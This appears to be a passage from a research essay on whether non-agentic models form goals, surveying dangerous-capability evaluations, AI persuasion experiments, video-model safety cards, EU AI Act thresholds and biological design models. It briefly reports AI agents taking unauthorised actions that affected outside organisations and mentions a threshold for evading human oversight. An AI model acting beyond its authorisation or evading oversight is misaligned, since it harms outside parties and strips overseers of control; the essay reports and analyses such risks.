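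Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this. They agree that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use them only in suitable settings. That seems right when the question is whether a system is pursuing a particular goal. The objection is harder to answer when the question is which goals a system has, because a formula that starts from a chosen reward can't reveal a goal that nobody thought to test.

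### A tiny network that learns what it has caused

All these networks learned to choose moves or predict good ones. In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) started with a network that did neither. It has fewer than 100,000 weights and predicts simple wave-like signals. Ye then added, in stages, the ability to act.

In the first stage, the network only predicted, and its internal activity settled into a stable pattern that it mostly returned to after a disturbance. But Ye trained only the layer that produces the predictions and kept the main weights random and fixed, so the pattern can't have come from learning to predict. Returning to a stable pattern also falls far short of having a goal, since a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl in much the same way.

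Ye then let the network's output change one of the signals, and trained the network to register whether it was acting. After that training stopped, a probe could still read this information with 94.9 per cent accuracy. In a comparison network, where random noise replaced the actions, accuracy fell to 53.9 per cent, close to chance. Ye concludes that a network retains information about its own actions only while this helps it predict.

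Even then, the network kept little record of what it had just done. Shortly after an action ended, a probe detected it only 12.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 56.5 per cent when Ye gave the network a running trace of its recent actions as an extra input.

Ye uses "agency" to mean a system's influence on what it observes, which is much less than pursuing an outcome. Ye is an independent researcher working alone, and most of the study's results come from a single run, so its conclusion is more a hypothesis than a finding. If the hypothesis holds for larger networks, there would be no reason to expect a perception model that never affects its own input to represent itself as a cause of anything.

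### Testing a model that takes no actions

Everitt and colleagues' formula is undefined for a system that cannot affect the outcome. If a face detector's output has no influence on who walks past its camera, the same number of people walk past under every policy, so the score is zero divided by zero.

With accuracy as the reward instead, the formula would give a number. But an ordinary classifier runs the same fixed computation on every image, so it cannot take fewer measurements or give up early. If it recognises a cup on a plain background and misses one on a cluttered table, the natural explanation is that it lacks the ability.

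The internal tests don't need actions. A probe needs only the network's activity, and an edit needs only an output that could change. Editing a classifier could show whether it uses some piece of information to choose a category. A video model allows a more interesting test, because its output can show a whole route. Researchers could adapt the Sokoban experiments roughly as follows:

1. Train a video model only to predict recordings of people playing Sokoban.
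2. Train a probe to read from its activity where each box will go, and check that the probe does better than one that sees only the picture.
3. Edit this activity in favour of a longer route, and see whether the player in the predicted video takes that route.

In a video generator, the edit would have to be made early, because the route through a maze mostly forms in the first few steps of noise removal. If the edit worked, it would show that prediction alone had produced a plan that controls the model's output, though the plan would still be that of the player shown in the video.

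To test whether the model has its own goal, researchers could train it on equal numbers of recordings of people pushing boxes onto targets and people deliberately trapping boxes in corners. A model that only predicts should continue each recording as that player would. If the model kept pushing boxes onto the targets in both kinds of recording, despite enough training to tell them apart, prediction would be a poor explanation for its behavior.

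The Sokoban network would allow an even closer comparison. Guez and colleagues also trained the same type of network to imitate an expert's moves, without rewards. Researchers could train one copy by reward and others to imitate players of different skill, then edit the plan in each and see how it changes once they stop editing. The copy trained by reward should return to a plan that solves the level, while a copy that imitates a careless player should return to a careless plan.

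## Where dangerous capabilities have first been recorded

The largest AI developers test new models for dangerous capabilities before release and publish some of the results. These tests and outside experiments give a rough record of which systems first showed which abilities. Nearly all the systems in the record are language models, and most can act as agents. This fits the idea that danger begins with language and action, but the record would look much the same if developers had rarely tested other kinds of systems.

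### The first systems to reach each threshold

OpenAI rates models' dangerous capabilities by level. In biology and chemistry, a model rated High could meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known threat. In cybersecurity, a High model could remove existing limits on the scale of attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Until April 2025, OpenAI also used a lower level, Medium, and tracked persuasion.

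Other companies set different thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protective measures. An alert threshold below each level gives early warning. Anthropic uses numbered safety levels, each with stricter protections than the one below.

The clearest record on long autonomous tasks comes from METR, a research organisation. It estimates the longest task that an agent completes half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need.

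| Date | System | Ability | Judgement or measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Persuasion | Medium |
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | Biology and chemistry | Medium |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Biology and chemistry | Level 3 protections, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biology and chemistry | High, as a precaution |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Cyber-offence | Alert threshold reached, but not the critical level |
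| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Cyber-offence | High, as a precaution |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Long tasks | At least 16 hours |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Cyber-offence | Critical |

All of these systems learned to predict text, some alongside images and sound, and their developers then trained them further. GPT-4o was mainly a chat model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1-preview reason at length, but people mostly used it to answer questions. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach ChatGPT agent to browse the web and operate a computer. GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding agent that OpenAI described as its first model trained directly to find software vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra can also work as an agent.

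The higher ratings therefore went to systems with more training to act. Those systems were also newer and probably took more computation to train, so the order of dates can't show which difference mattered.

Several of the ratings are precautions. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the stronger safeguards. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro later in 2025 and found that the model's answers about weapons were accurate but usually not detailed or novel enough to help much. Outside testers found that the model might save time for people with technical training, but gave others minimal help and sometimes made them do worse.

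A randomised trial with models from mid-2025 also found no significant improvement in novices' overall success at laboratory work. One reason may be that the work requires tacit knowledge, which people learn only by practice. Another is that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to an analysis by SecureBio and RAND that Homeland Security News Wire summarises. These results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

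The evidence on cyber-offence is stronger, because testers can let a model attack a practice system and see whether it succeeds. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from less than a tenth in late 2023. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's older set, but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish.

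By October 2026, Google could no longer rule out that one of its models was close to a critical level of dangerous capability. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the company as saying that Argon, without safeguards, might be approaching Google's thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Google also couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching the threshold for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns the ability to evade human oversight. Later that month, Google announced a successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and gave it first to selected cybersecurity experts, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*.

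The length of tasks that agents can complete has also grown quickly. METR's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, was about four minutes. Its figure for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower bound, because its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Google says that Carbon has worked for days on engineering problems inside the company. Even so, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although models have automated some parts of the work. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had taken unauthorised actions that affected outside organisations.

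### How much persuasion depends on size

Persuasion has the least settled thresholds. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* points out that GPT-4o's Medium rating covered mixed results. OpenAI had found that the model's writing just crossed the threshold but its voice did not. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework the following year, whereas Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) still calls this level exploratory. Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but no better than earlier models, and did not reach the alert threshold.

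Outside experiments provide much clearer evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

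The models differed in training computation by a factor of more than 10,000. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open models the same further training on 100,000 sample conversations. They also compared commercial models, used different prompts and added training designed to make models more persuasive.

| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation, all models | 1.6 |
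| Ten times the computation, with the same chat training | 1.8 |
| Ten times the computation, among companies' own versions | 0.3, not reliably above zero |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| A second model chooses the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o appear to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. The newer one moved opinions by 11.8 points, so its post-training accounts for roughly 30 per cent of its effect. Each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.6 points, so a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to get the same improvement from size.

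Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that near-term gains in persuasion will probably come more from post-training and prompts than from model size. That seems right for leading models, which are already large, but size matters a great deal over the whole range. The largest open model in the comparison used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest, which corresponds to a gain of almost 7 points in persuasion at the rate for models with the same chat training.

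Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Prompting them to use facts and evidence worked better than prompting them to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values, but it also made some models less accurate. A language model with web search rated 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate under this prompt, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers, who rated a sample of the claims. Telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims.

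### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports later experiments that compared newer models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

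| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After this coaching, they made more factual claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the average for AI.

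The AI's main advantage was the amount it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims predicted most of the variation in persuasion.

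The researchers then tested whether AI could change what people do. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a company that had raised money for the charity for years.

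Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new decision about donating. The participants had agreed to take part in paid studies, and other people may not want to discuss politics with a chatbot for 14 minutes.

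Even at human speed, though, the AI performed about as well as elite debaters. The researchers chose the position it argued for, so it didn't need a goal of its own. But it had to produce text, and making an image classifier larger would not give it that ability.

### What text teaches and what training to act adds

Comparing a model before and after post-training can help separate what it learned by predicting text from what it learned by acting. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the open models in the 2025 experiments, was trained on ordinary text and then on sample conversations, with no training to persuade. It still moved opinions by about 6 points.

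To increase this effect, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, Llama generated at least 12 possible replies, and the second model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect to about 9 points, matching the older GPT-4o, without changing Llama's weights. Like the program that chose between maze videos, the second model only selected from what the first could already produce.

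About two-thirds of the final effect was therefore present before any selection for persuasion. Training the open models to imitate 9,000 highly persuasive conversations added almost nothing. A model can become persuasive by learning to predict text, without being trained to act over many steps.

Reinforcement learning seems to matter more when a task requires many steps that depend on each other. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its base language model with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to more than 70 per cent. Hacking into a well-defended network also requires many dependent steps, so similar training could plausibly produce large gains there.

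These comparisons separate the effects of post-training from those of the earlier training on text. They can't show what the same post-training would do to a model that had seen only images. DeepSeek's base model had already been trained on a great deal of written mathematics, and the reinforcement learning built on that. An image encoder with no language would provide much less to build on, and would first need some way to write an answer.

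### How developers assess video generators

Developers publish safety assessments of video generators, which have a richer output than image classifiers. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that people in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generated videos, looking for violence, sexual content, misinformation and ways around the safeguards. OpenAI also considered the four dangerous abilities in its framework at the time, and found no evidence of significant risk from three of them: cyber-offence, weapons and autonomy. It explained that these risks are closely tied to models that work with computer systems, scientific knowledge or autonomous decisions, which it considered beyond Sora's scope.

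OpenAI did see a possible risk from persuasion. A person could use Sora to impersonate someone, spread false information or trick a victim into giving something away, so the company restricted videos of public figures and added hidden marks and other records to show that a video came from AI. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments studied persuasion through conversation. We can't use those experiments to judge how persuasive a video generator is, because a video persuades by looking real and can't answer an objection.

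Sora 2 added sound and more realistic physics. In the introduction to the model's safety card, OpenAI names misleading videos and the use of people's likenesses without consent as new risks, and doesn't mention cyber-offence, weapons or autonomy. At launch, OpenAI barred users from uploading videos or realistic photographs of people. It withdrew the Sora product in April 2026.

Google did look for some of these abilities in its video generator, Veo 3. The *Veo 3 Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports little evidence of risk from self-replication, tool use or cyber-offence, but "limited domain specific capability" for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The card doesn't explain how Google tested for this, so it is unclear what the capability is. A video might show relevant equipment without giving usable instructions. Veo 3 could also produce fake videos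 of real people, but Google found them worse than those from specialised tools.

The division between video and language models has since become less clear. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), Omni Flash combines "Gemini's intelligence" with Google's models for generating media. It takes text, images, sound and video as input, produces video with sound, and can edit a video through conversation. Google describes content safety reviews and attempts by specialist teams to make the model break its rules. The card includes no frontier threshold results for Omni Flash, though it links to the report on Gemini 3 Pro, a different model. Google has restricted the model's ability to change what people say in a video until the company better understands how to offer this safely.

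By comparison, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, as well as loss of control. Grok 4.20 is a language model, so these risks apply to it more directly than to a system such as Omni Flash. But such a system might express some of the same knowledge in speech or on-screen text, and results for another Gemini model can't show how much.

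### Where European rules separate general models from narrow ones

European law uses a similar division to decide which developers must assess dangerous capabilities. The AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

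The Commission singled out language because people use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It also included image and video generators because, although their abilities are usually narrower, they can produce many kinds of content for different purposes. A model that meets the rough test can still fall outside the rules if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include models that only transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather, even if their training took 10²⁴ operations.

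By this test, a video generator such as Sora could count as a general-purpose model. Large image encoders such as ViT-22B and DINOv3 would not, because they produce numbers rather than words or pictures, even though both took more than 10²³ operations to train. A company could keep enlarging such an encoder without bringing it under these rules.

Under the EU AI Act, only the most capable general-purpose models must be assessed for systemic risk. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission can designate others. This threshold concentrates testing on large language models, which makes sense if testers have limited time, but it also means that future test results will mostly be about those models.

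### Why narrow models rarely appear in the record

Company policies similarly concentrate testing on frontier models. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses a new frontier model for critical capabilities before its first external release. For models behind the frontier, the framework says only that Google "may" check whether such an assessment is needed. Those checks take account of a model's size and modality (the kinds of data it handles), so being small or visual could be part of why a model isn't tested further.

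The absence of narrow models from the record is weak evidence that they lack dangerous capabilities when they are tested far less than language models. As a hypothetical example, suppose developers test 100 language models and find a dangerous capability in nine of them, then test two narrow models and find none. Even if narrow models were just as likely to have such a capability, the chance of finding none in two tests would be 0.91², or about 83 per cent.

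For some abilities, however, more tests would not change the result. We know without testing that a face detector can't hold a political conversation, so the lack of such a test doesn't mean we have missed a capability.

Training computation is a weaker explanation for the gap, since ViT-22B took about as much to train as GPT-3. But nobody has trained an image encoder with as much computation as GPT-6 Astra, so computation could still explain some of the gap.

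Testing an encoder by itself can miss information that another program could use, so a negative result is more informative when testers first connect the model to a suitable output. Google's framework similarly calls for giving frontier models extra software and computation during tests, so that the results reflect what people could build with them.

### Biological design models

Biological design models are the main example of models that can be dangerous without being agents. They propose or analyse biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, and researchers use them to look for new medicines and to understand disease. Many learn much as self-supervised encoders and language models do, by predicting missing or later parts of natural sequences. They can be trained without acting, talking to people or earning rewards for what happens in the world.

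Some of these models can nevertheless produce designs with hazardous uses. In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the host describes an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses. The experiment is a warning about what the technology might make possible, but the viruses infect bacteria, not humans, so it doesn't show that a model has produced a human pathogen. Turning a harmful design into a weapon would also require skill, materials and intent.

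Biosecurity researchers already treat these systems as a separate problem. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) discusses the governance of biological AI tools separately from the biological risks of general-purpose AI. It also covers controls on biological data and on orders for synthetic DNA. Those controls can work whether a person wrote the design or got it from a model, and whether or not an agent was involved.

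Large biological models can also fall outside the Commission's rough test. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, more than ViT-22B, but it produces descriptions of proteins instead of text, speech, images or video. Testing whether ESM3 can hold a conversation or carry out a long task would be a poor way to judge its risks.

As with face and target recognition, the person using a biological design model supplies the purpose. The model is more hazardous than an ordinary image classifier because it can produce a new design, not just assign an input to a listed category. A general agent might make such a model easier to use by choosing the right tools and interpreting their results, but a trained specialist can do both without an agent.

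In March 2022, more than two years before GPT-4o's rating, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that software they used to search for medicines could also propose thousands of toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. They chose the search's aim themselves, as an exercise for a conference on the misuse of science, and made none of the molecules.
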